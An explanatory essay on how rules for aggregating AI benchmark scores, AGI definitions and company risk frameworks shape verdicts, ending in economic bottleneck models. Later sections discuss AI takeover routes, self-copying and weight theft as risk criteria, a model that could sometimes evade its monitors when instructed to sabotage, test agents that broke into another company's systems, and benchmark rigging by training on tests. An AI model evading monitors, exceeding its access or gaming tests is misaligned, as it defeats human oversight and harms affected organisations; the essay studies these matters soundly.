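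The institute also asked the same panel when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with 80 per cent success. The median answer was 2030, 20 years before the median date for AGI. The same people gave both answers, so differences in general optimism about AI cannot explain the gap. Most of it must come from the AGI definition's breadth, high percentile and other conditions, though the survey cannot separate their effects.

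Forecast dates also move when the definition stays the same. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), Metaculus's harder question, had a median of June 2033 in October 2025. By 2026 the median had moved forward by about two and a half years. FutureSearch reports that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in early 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic. To compare forecasters, FutureSearch had to treat them as using one definition, that AI can automate most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. Its author admits that this is a stretch for some of them.

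The experts in the institute's survey may need to make a similar revision. Their median forecast was that AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success at the end of 2026. On 8 May 2026, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

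## How AI leaderboard rankings depend on the rule

Leaderboards rank existing models against each other, whereas a definition of AGI sets a standard that a system meets or misses. The ranking usually combines each model's results on several benchmarks, and the order can change with the method of combining them.

### Averages and win rates

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs a family of leaderboards called HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). The early versions ranked models by *mean win rate*. A model's win rate on a benchmark is the share of its rivals it beats, and its mean win rate is the average over all the benchmarks. If there are no ties, this gives the same ranking as treating each benchmark as a voter and using the *Borda count*, a voting method in which a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower.

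Among the three fictional systems, P beats both rivals on reasoning and perception, one on knowledge and neither on memory, so it has five wins out of a possible eight. Q has four and R has three. P's weak memory has little effect on its total, which would still be five wins if its memory score were 44 instead of 20.

Suppose two more systems join the leaderboard, each scoring 50 on all four abilities. Q beats both on every ability, but P loses to both on memory.

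| Mean win rate | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three systems | 63% | 50% | 38% |
| Five systems | 69% | 75% | 44% |

Q moves ahead of P, although neither has changed and both newcomers are worse than Q at everything.

Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) switched to the mean score in *HELM Capabilities* partly because of this dependence on the other models and partly because tiny differences in scores can reverse the order of closely matched models. They tested 22 models on general knowledge, graduate-level science, instruction following, dialogue and competition mathematics. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first with a mean of 0.679, mainly because of its mathematics score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a mean of 0.674 and was the best model on both knowledge and science, while two other models led on instruction following and dialogue. An extra 2.5 percentage points on any one test would have put Claude level with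 Gemini.

Xu and colleagues had to convert the dialogue scores from a 1-to-10 scale to a 0-to-1 scale before averaging. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores.

### Weighted indexes and fitted abilities

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Version 4.3 gave 30 per cent each to agents and general ability, and 20 per cent each to coding and scientific reasoning.

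When a model's total is the average of four category scores, a shortfall in one category lowers the total by a quarter of that shortfall. Raschka's gallery of language models lists Mistral Large 4 with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, and a total of 26.0. The total would be 23.7 under the geometric mean, 21.5 under the harmonic mean and 13.0 under the minimum. If the model had scored zero for science, its listed total would still be 22.8.

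The index has vetoes only within individual tasks. One of its tests, AutomationBench-AA, checks whether a model can carry out office work across several apps. The model scores zero on a task if it breaks any guardrail, a condition that holds at the start and must still hold at the end. In the coding test FrontierCode, a solution scores zero if it fails any blocking check.

The index then averages these zeros with all the other scores. AutomationBench-AA accounts for 5 of the 100 points, so a model that broke a guardrail in a tenth of the tasks and did the rest perfectly would lose half a point. A company that could not tolerate such mistakes would need to look at the model's score on that test separately.

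Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains that the weights reflect how often each capability appears in the field's work. An accountant could reasonably give more weight to a capability that is rarely needed but where mistakes are serious.

The research organisation Epoch AI takes a different approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model has a single underlying ability, and that each benchmark has its own difficulty and its own sensitivity to that ability. It then finds the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Psychologists developed this kind of model, known as item response theory, for examinations. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

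expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its sensitivity. Models can take different tests because *d* accounts for how hard each one is, so 50 per cent on a hard benchmark can indicate more ability than 80 per cent on an easy one.

This method is also compensatory. If two benchmarks have the same difficulty and sensitivity, a model that scores 90 and 30 gets the same ability estimate as one that scores 60 on both, because 60 is the best single prediction for each model's scores. The formula treats the first model's low score as prediction error. Like the defence of a total IQ, this makes sense only if the abilities being measured are strongly correlated.

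### When the choice of average matters little

In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on tasks with long inputs, such as finding passages, answering questions and understanding code. They measured eight abilities, averaged them within three categories, and combined the three category scores with a harmonic mean. To see whether using the harmonic mean mattered, they repeated the ranking with other rules. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the original ranking (1 means the rankings are identical) and the largest number of places any model moved. Input length is in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

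| Rule | Inputs up to 128,000 tokens | Largest move | Inputs up to 1 million tokens | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.998 | 2 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.995 | 3 | 0.997 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0.945 | 7 | 0.988 | 2 |

The three means rank models in nearly the same order, although they can give very different scores. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 90, 90 and 30. Its arithmetic mean is 70. They print its harmonic mean as 50.6, but the correct figure is 3/(1/90 + 1/90 + 1/30) = 54.

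One reason for the agreement is that models that do well on one ability tend to do well on the others. Among the seven abilities that Huang and colleagues measured at several input lengths, the average rank correlation between pairs was 0.64 for inputs up to 128,000 tokens. The models also differed widely in overall quality, with final scores from 33 to 78, and any sensible rule ranks a model first if it is much better at everything.

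Averaging within categories also reduces the effect of a weakness before the harmonic mean is taken. Code understanding had a correlation of only 0.07 with finding passages, but it is averaged with three other abilities in its category. Suppose a model scores 20 on code and 80 on the other seven abilities. Its category scores are 80, 65 and 80, which have a harmonic mean of 74.3 and an arithmetic mean of 75. A harmonic mean of all eight abilities would be 58.2. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the choice of rule would matter little for uneven profiles.

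The choice of what to measure had a larger effect. Extending the inputs from 128,000 to 1 million tokens moved seven models by at least two places, including GPT-5.2, which fell from fourth to eighth. Kimi-K2.6 ranked 18th on basic operations such as finding passages but 6th on practical applications.

Park and Kim (2026), in *PRISM-VLM*, found larger shifts when one ability was nearly independent of the rest. They tested 42 small models that process images and text, and combined seven scores with a harmonic mean. One score measured whether a model kept a correct answer when the user pushed back, and it correlated at no more than 0.26 with any other. Switching between the arithmetic and harmonic means moved some models by up to ten places, even though the rank correlation stayed at or above 0.94.

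Claude Haiku 4.5 is ahead of InternVL3.5-2B by arithmetic mean, 0.55 to 0.53, but far behind by harmonic mean, 0.31 to 0.47. It scored 0.078 on resisting pressure and between 0.37 and 0.84 on the other six measures, and a single very low score lowers the harmonic mean much more than the arithmetic mean.

But Haiku's low score came mostly from changing its answer when the user merely expressed doubt. When Park and Kim counted only the cases in which a model adopted a false answer that the user suggested, Haiku scored 0.78. They regard this as an upper bound, because models that had already changed their answer were never shown the false one. With this score, Haiku's harmonic mean would roughly double to 0.61, while its arithmetic mean would rise only from 0.55 to 0.65. The result of a rule that penalises weak scores therefore depends heavily on how the testers define the weakest one.

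### Accuracy against speed and length

Rankings are much less stable when the criteria conflict. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studies HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Besides accuracy, HELM records how long each model takes and how long its answers are. The table shows three models' results in formal logic.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
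|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Under majority voting, one model beats another if it is better on at least two of the three criteria, with shorter times and answers counting as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These results form a cycle, so majority voting cannot rank the three models.

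Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such circle in 51 of the 57 subjects. That count makes circles seem more common than they are, because they searched every trio of models on every trio of six measures, about 30,000 combinations per subject, and a single circle was enough for a subject to count. A better guide is how often majority voting fails for a given comparison. With accuracy, time and length as the criteria, majority voting produced a proper ranking in 81 per cent of 4,731 cases (83 groups of models on each subject).

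Ranking models by their average rank avoids circles, but the order again depends on which other models are included. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models in each subject, ranked them by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. In world history, adding Llama-2 dropped Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's rank for speed without affecting GPT-3.5's.

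The difference from *ATLAS* comes largely from the criteria. Models that are good at one long-text task tend to be good at others, while accurate models are often slow.

The two studies also measured stability differently. Huang and colleagues compared whole rankings, while Gordienko and colleagues counted any subject with a single circle or reversal. By the stricter standard, the arithmetic and harmonic means in *ATLAS* also give different rankings, because switching between them moved at least one model by three places.

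Gordienko and colleagues also combined three measures of accuracy, and majority voting always produced a proper ranking. But all three measures check whether the answer is right and differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow, so they were almost certain to agree. With two accuracy measures and either time or length, voting still produced a proper ranking in 99.9 per cent of cases.

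### Arrow's theorem and its exceptions

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can meet every reasonable demand. Applied to leaderboards, his theorem says that with at least three models and two criteria, no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings by the individual criteria.
- It always produces a complete ranking without circles, though ties are allowed.
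- If every criterion ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how each criterion ranks those two, and not on any other model.
- No single criterion decides every comparison on which it has a strict preference.

Each familiar rule breaks at least one condition. Majority voting can produce cycles, and the Borda count and mean win rate let the order of two models depend on the others. A lexicographic rule makes its most important criterion a dictator, because that criterion alone orders any two models that don't tie on it.

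Arrow's theorem does not apply to the arithmetic mean, because the theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, and the mean uses the size of the differences between scores. If the scales are fixed in advance, adding a model cannot change how the mean orders the others. But to average accuracy with speed, somebody has to decide how many seconds are worth a point of accuracy.

The other option is to stop requiring a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues examined three patterns of rankings under which majority voting satisfies the remaining conditions. The first two also require an odd number of criteria.

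- In *single-peaked* rankings, the models can stand in a line, for example from small to large, so that on each criterion they get steadily worse in both directions away from the best one. With three models, this means that at least one of them never comes last.
- In *group-separable* rankings, any set of three or more models splits into two groups such that each criterion puts one group entirely above the other. The criteria need not agree on which group is better. With three models, at least one of them never comes second.
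- In *distance-restricted* rankings of the strictest kind, any two criteria disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The formal logic example fits none of the three patterns, because each model comes first once, second once and last once. On a set of questions about human ageing, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was second for accuracy and speed and first for length. It never came last, so the rankings were single-peaked, and it beat both GPT-3.5 and a later version of GPT-4 by two criteria to one.

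Majority voting often works even when none of these patterns holds. Gordienko and colleagues also tested majority voting on PMLB and OpenML, two collections of datasets for simpler machine-learning programs.

| Collection | Criteria | Complete ranking | One model beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU, 4,731 cases | Accuracy, time, length | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB, 63 datasets | Accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 81% | 95% |
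| OpenML, 80 datasets | Accuracy, training time, prediction time | 50% | 76% |

Only four of the OpenML datasets fit one of the patterns, but voting gave a complete ranking for 40. When voting does not give a complete ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend choosing the model that beats all the others, if there is one. If there is none, they suggest taking the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside the group, then choosing from it by whatever matters most for the application, such as accuracy.

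Measurement error also adds some doubt about the rankings. On HELM MMLU, changes of up to 5 per cent in the recorded times could alter the ranking in 19 per cent of the cases where there was one, and change the winner in 8 per cent.

### Training on the test

Developers have an incentive to raise their models' rankings, and some aggregation rules make this easier than others. One way to cheat is to train a model on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to cheat on to reach the top. They covered 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the median over the models.

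| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard, out of 24 | MMLU, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Mean score | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Majority voting | 12 | 29 |

The mean is easier to manipulate than the mean win rate because an inflated score on one test makes up for a shortfall on another. Suppose a model scores 50 on each of 24 tests and the leader scores 80 on each, so the model trails by 24 × 30 = 720 points in total. Each test on which its developer cheats to score 100 adds 50 points, so cheating on 15 tests is enough to take the lead. Under the mean win rate, a score of 100 counts no more than narrowly beating the best rival. If the leader is first on every test before the cheating and the other model is in the middle of a large field, the developer has to cheat on all 24.

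These figures describe a typical model, but a developer with a strong model has more reason to cheat and needs a smaller gain to reach first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1 per cent of the models could reach the top by cheating on five tasks or fewer when ranked by the mean, compared with 0.5 per cent under the mean win rate and 0.3 per cent under majority voting. By that measure, majority voting is the hardest of the three to manipulate.

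The calculation assumes that training on a test gives a perfect score on it and leaves the other scores unchanged. Real gains may be smaller, and scores on other tests may fall. The same study proves that finding the smallest set of tests to cheat on is *NP-hard* under the Borda count and the mean win rate, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because standard software solved the real cases, including the one with 4,507 models.

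Gordienko and colleagues also assume that the set of competing models is fixed. If developers can add models to the leaderboard, they can change the order of existing models under the mean win rate, but not under the mean. For example, the maker of Q could move Q above P without improving it, by submitting two weak systems that score 50 on everything.

Releasing many models can also help on leaderboards that use other rules. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies with more public models on the site tend to have a higher best score. Some of this may be luck from repeated attempts, as with retaking an exam, but companies that release many models may also be better at building them.

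To prevent gaming, Artificial Analysis relies partly on tests with private tasks or answers, and it raised their weight from 40 to 45 per cent in version 4.3 of its index. Whichever rule combines the scores, developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, but they can train on similar ones.

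## When one capability is enough

A model that ranks tenth on a leaderboard could still be the best at breaking into computers. That would matter much more to a power company worried about attacks on its grid than to a company choosing an office assistant. Several writers on AI risk argue that a single exceptional ability could have a *transformative impact*, meaning effects on the scale of the largest past economic or technological changes, good or bad. If they are right, the highest score in a model's profile matters most, and averaging the scores can hide a dangerous ability.

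### Routes to a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six "superpowers" that an AI could have: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI with only the first could use it to acquire the other five, so one might be enough.

Bostrom also suspects that building a machine with any one superpower would require solving the general problem of AI. If so, a system with one superpower would probably be good at most other things too, and its maximum and average scores would indicate a similar level of danger. He allows for exceptions, such as a specialised engineering AI that invents an overwhelmingly powerful technology but has no other skills.

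A *decisive strategic advantage* is a position strong enough for complete world domination (EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*). Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that this bar is too high, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to rule the world. He proposes a lower bar, the *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) gives the example of an AI that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people without taking over.

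An AI could gain such an advantage by exploiting spare computing power, thinking much faster than people or improving itself. People could also gradually hand over more of the economy to AI systems. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that these routes are not mutually exclusive, since an AI that gained power slowly could later find a way to increase it quickly. Showing that rapid self-improvement is impossible would therefore answer only part of the argument.

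Hendrycks and colleagues make a related point alongside their definition of AGI. They name several types of AI that could matter strategically and could arrive before or after AGI:

- *Pandemic AI* can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
- *Cyberwarfare AI* can design and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Self-Sustaining AI* can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself.
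- *Recursive AI* can do all the research needed to create much better AI systems without human help.

A system could belong to one of these types and still fall short of AGI if, for example, it could not process sound.

But being superhuman at something is not enough. Chess programs have been better than any person for decades, and AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than people can, yet neither has made the world unrecognisable. The argument needs a list of abilities that could have very large effects, with a cutoff for each, because the overall maximum could come from an ability that is not on the list.

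### Risk categories at AI companies

AI companies have built this kind of list into their safety rules. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* and TechFinitive's *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework means board can veto CEO Sam Altman*. OpenAI explained that abilities in different fields may improve at different rates, so waiting for all the ratings to rise together would be less safe.

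OpenAI rated each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. One category with an unacceptable rating was enough to block release, so the rule was disjunctive for danger and conjunctive for release.

Most of the category definitions were disjunctive too. A model counted as critical for autonomy if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world, steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or do AI research without human help.

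Using the highest category rating as the overall rating ignores how capabilities combine. A model rated medium in all four categories got the same overall rating as one rated medium in persuasion and low in the rest, although the first model could trick an employee into revealing a password and then use it to break in. OpenAI acknowledged that the categories were likely to interact, and said it had grouped the risks partly for convenience.

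A rule of this kind also misses any danger that is not on its list. In 2025 OpenAI reduced its main categories to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved others, such as a model's ability to copy itself or bypass safety mechanisms, to a separate research list (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). It dropped persuasion because it thought the category did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that the old critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

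The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High in any category, and a Critical rating also requires safeguards during development. Each category is rated separately, so a low rating in one still cannot make up for a high rating in another.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also allows a dangerous capability in one category to trigger stricter protections. In May 2025 the company applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It did not need to find a similar danger in AI research. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 but still assesses threats separately.

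### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the ratings:

| Category | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High |
| AI self-improvement | Below High |

If an evaluator counted Critical as 2, High as 1 and anything lower as 0, Astra's average would be 1, the same as a model rated High in all three categories. Averaging would therefore not have triggered the stricter rules for development.

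To be rated Critical in cybersecurity, a model must meet either of two conditions. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests, Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

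The first condition was much stricter in 2023, when it required a model to exploit "all software projects", which hardly any test could establish. The second condition has stayed the same. Changing the cutoff in one category can therefore affect the verdict as much as changing the rule that combines the categories.

OpenAI began restricting Astra before it was sure of the rating:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
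|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities |

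The rating was only one reason for the delays. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the two-week pause followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

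A Critical rating delayed and restricted the release but did not prevent it, because OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Under this rule, good safeguards can make up for a dangerous ability, but weakness in another category cannot. OpenAI has a lot of discretion because it decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

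OpenAI has since proposed limits based partly on a general measure of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company favours combining *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other evaluations. A general measure could give early warning if dangerous abilities rise with overall ability, but it would be less useful for a model trained intensively in one field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

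### Capabilities as chains of steps

Each capability on these lists usually combines several. Hendrycks and colleagues require Pandemic AI to design a pathogen and also produce it. A hacker has to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it, get past other defences and often stay hidden. Someone who can do all but one of these steps may achieve nothing.

OpenAI's biology tests focus on the steps that would hold an attacker back. For the High level, OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially knowing what to do when an experiment fails. It compares a model with experts on four tests of this skill. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated Astra's scores with every refusal counted as correct.

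| Test | Cutoff | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four cutoffs, one of them only because of the adjustment. OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. A conjunctive rule would have given a lower rating, but the tests all measure similar skills, so failing one is weak evidence that a novice would get stuck.

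OpenAI's tests for the Critical level use harmless tasks, such as predicting how a change to a protein affects its function, to assess whether a model can design new biological threats. Astra missed the cutoff on all four current tests, so OpenAI did not rate it Critical. This reasoning depends on design being a real obstacle and on the tasks measuring design ability well. OpenAI describes the cutoffs as preliminary, and three of the four tests are new.

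### Average progress and complete attacks

An average number of completed steps can give a misleading picture of a chain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated attack on a company's network that has 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported these results for two Anthropic models:

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
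| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |

An average of 16 completed steps does not show how often a model finishes an attack. In a 32-step attack, a model that always stops after step 16 has that average but never takes over the network. A model that finishes half its attacks and fails at the first step in the others has the same average and takes over the network half the time.

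Mythos's average also combines complete and incomplete attacks. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in ten attempts, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The difference that matters most to a network's owner is that Mythos completed three attacks and Opus 4.6 completed none.

Partial progress can still show that a model is getting close to a dangerous ability. It can also matter directly, since an attacker may steal valuable data before reaching the last step, or a person may be able to finish what the model started.

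ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI gave Astra, has the same problem. It uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model earns credit for reaching any of 16 checkpoints, and gets full credit if it runs code of its choice in any of five attempts. A model could score about 50 per cent by reaching eight checkpoints on every flaw without completing an attack, or by completing attacks on about half the flaws and making no progress on the rest.

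Astra scored 100 per cent, which required success on every flaw. But the flaws were already public, and in one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another one it recalled. OpenAI therefore tested it on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. Astra completed far more attacks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

### Access, defences and persistence

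A model that completes an attack in a test may still fail in the real world. The institute's simulated network had no active defenders. If failed attempts have no consequences, a model that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Against a real company, the first failure might alert the security team, which could then fix the vulnerability.

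OpenAI also puts a condition on Astra's ability, saying the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". Most users get a version trained to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

A determined attacker can keep trying. If each request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, at least one of ten would succeed 59 per cent of the time. OpenAI adds other protections, so the real chance should be lower, but the defence still has to hold on every attempt. One of OpenAI's tests uses this conjunctive rule, counting a model as safe only if it resists every attempt in a series.

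The same ability can also help defenders. A browser's makers could use a model like Astra to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. The strategic value of an ability therefore depends on who else has it, and a technology that could have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. The damage also depends on how long an attacker can keep going, since an intruder removed within an hour will usually do less harm than one who stays for months.

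Serious harm can also happen below the highest rating, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, took no part in the break-in. OpenAI believes its normal safeguards for released models would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the agents' access and the missing safeguards mattered at least as much as the rating.

### Any one of several complete chains

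The disjunctive argument is more accurate if it refers to complete routes instead of single abilities. Each route to a large impact needs several abilities, and one open route is enough. In symbols, with *x* for each ability on a route and *c* for its cutoff, a system can have the impact if

max over routes of (min over the route's abilities of (*x* − *c*)) ≥ 0.

Suppose one route requires at least 85 on both knowledge and reasoning, and another requires at least 60 on both memory and perception. Of the three fictional systems, P can take the first route and Q can take the second. R can take neither, but a rule that used only each system's highest score would choose R, because its 100 for knowledge is the highest score in the table.

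The same structure helps estimate probabilities. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with five independent steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time. Each route succeeds 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), and at least one of the three succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Making one step on one route certain to succeed raises that route's chance to 41 per cent and the overall chance to only 73 per cent.

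A single ability matters much more if it is the only one missing. Suppose a group of criminals can reliably do every step of an attack except one, which they manage 5 per cent of the time. An AI that helps them do that step 90 per cent of the time raises the chance of a successful attack from 5 to 90 per cent, even if it is useless at everything else. This is the strongest case for judging an AI by its highest score, because people can do the other steps. This is also why a safety framework has to consider who will use a model, since a novice may need help with ten steps and an expert with only one.

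Routes often share steps, which weakens the disjunctive argument. If two of the five steps in the earlier example are common to all three routes, the overall chance of success falls from 70 to 57 per cent. If one of those shared steps has only a 10 per cent chance of success, the overall chance cannot exceed 10 per cent, however many routes there are. Security teams can therefore greatly reduce the overall chance by blocking a step that most routes need, such as reaching the internet or staying undetected.

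Monitoring is meant to block the second of these. OpenAI's monitors check Astra's written reasoning as well as its actions, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. In other tests, though, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK institute found that Astra followed an instruction restricting what it wrote in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra could use this control to evade a monitor.

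## When the weakest task limits the economic effect

An AI that supplies the one missing step can let a group of hackers succeed where they would otherwise fail. Economic growth may instead be limited by the tasks AI does worst, because an economy consists of thousands of interdependent tasks, and an AI that excels at some of them leaves the rest undone. Many economists therefore expect very large economic effects only when AI can do nearly everything.

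### Elasticity of substitution

Economists usually state this argument with the *constant-elasticity production function*. For two equally weighted tasks with outputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, total output is

*Y* = ((*x*₁^((*s* − 1)/*s*) + *x*₂^((*s* − 1)/*s*))/2)^(*s*/(*s* − 1))

Here *s* is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to machines, a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of machines to labour by *s* per cent. Inputs are *complements* if *s* is below 1 and *substitutes* if it is above 1.

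The function is a power mean with exponent (*s* − 1)/*s*. An elasticity of 0 gives the minimum, 1 gives the geometric mean, and an infinite elasticity gives the ordinary mean. The exponent is never above 1, so no function of this kind gives an uneven profile a higher value than an even one with the same average.

Suppose each task starts with an output of 1, and AI makes the first task 100 times more productive. In the last column of the table, one worker does both tasks and can shift time from the first to the second.

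| Elasticity | Exponent | Total output, time fixed | Total output, time shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | −3 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Infinite | 1 | 50 | 100 |

When the elasticity of substitution between two tasks is below 1, improving only one of them can raise output only up to a limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, making the first task a million times more productive would only double total output, or quadruple it if the worker moved time to the second task. Buyers also pay less and less for the improved task. With time fixed, a hundredfold improvement cuts its share of the value from a half to about 1 per cent, and the rest goes to the task that AI did not improve.

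### O-rings and weak links

Michael Kremer's O-ring model (1993) takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. As *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) explains, the whole process fails if any one step fails. Output is proportional to the qualities of the tasks multiplied together, where quality is the chance of doing a task properly. If making an item takes ten tasks and workers do each properly 95 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of the items work. A machine that does one of the tasks perfectly raises that share only to 63 per cent. Improving all ten tasks to 99 per cent raises it to 90 per cent.

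In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a cook who follows most of a recipe but still ruins the dinner.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in 2019. In their model, AI gradually takes over tasks from people. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), bottlenecks can hold back growth while some tasks remain unautomated, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

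The next table shows how much total output depends on the last tasks to be automated. Each entry is total output as a multiple of its starting level. The entries are upper limits because they assume many equally weighted tasks and unlimited AI output on the automated ones.

| Tasks automated | Elasticity 0.5, people stay put | Elasticity 0.5, people move to the other tasks | Elasticity 0.25, people stay put | Elasticity 0.25, people move |
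|---|---|---|---|---|
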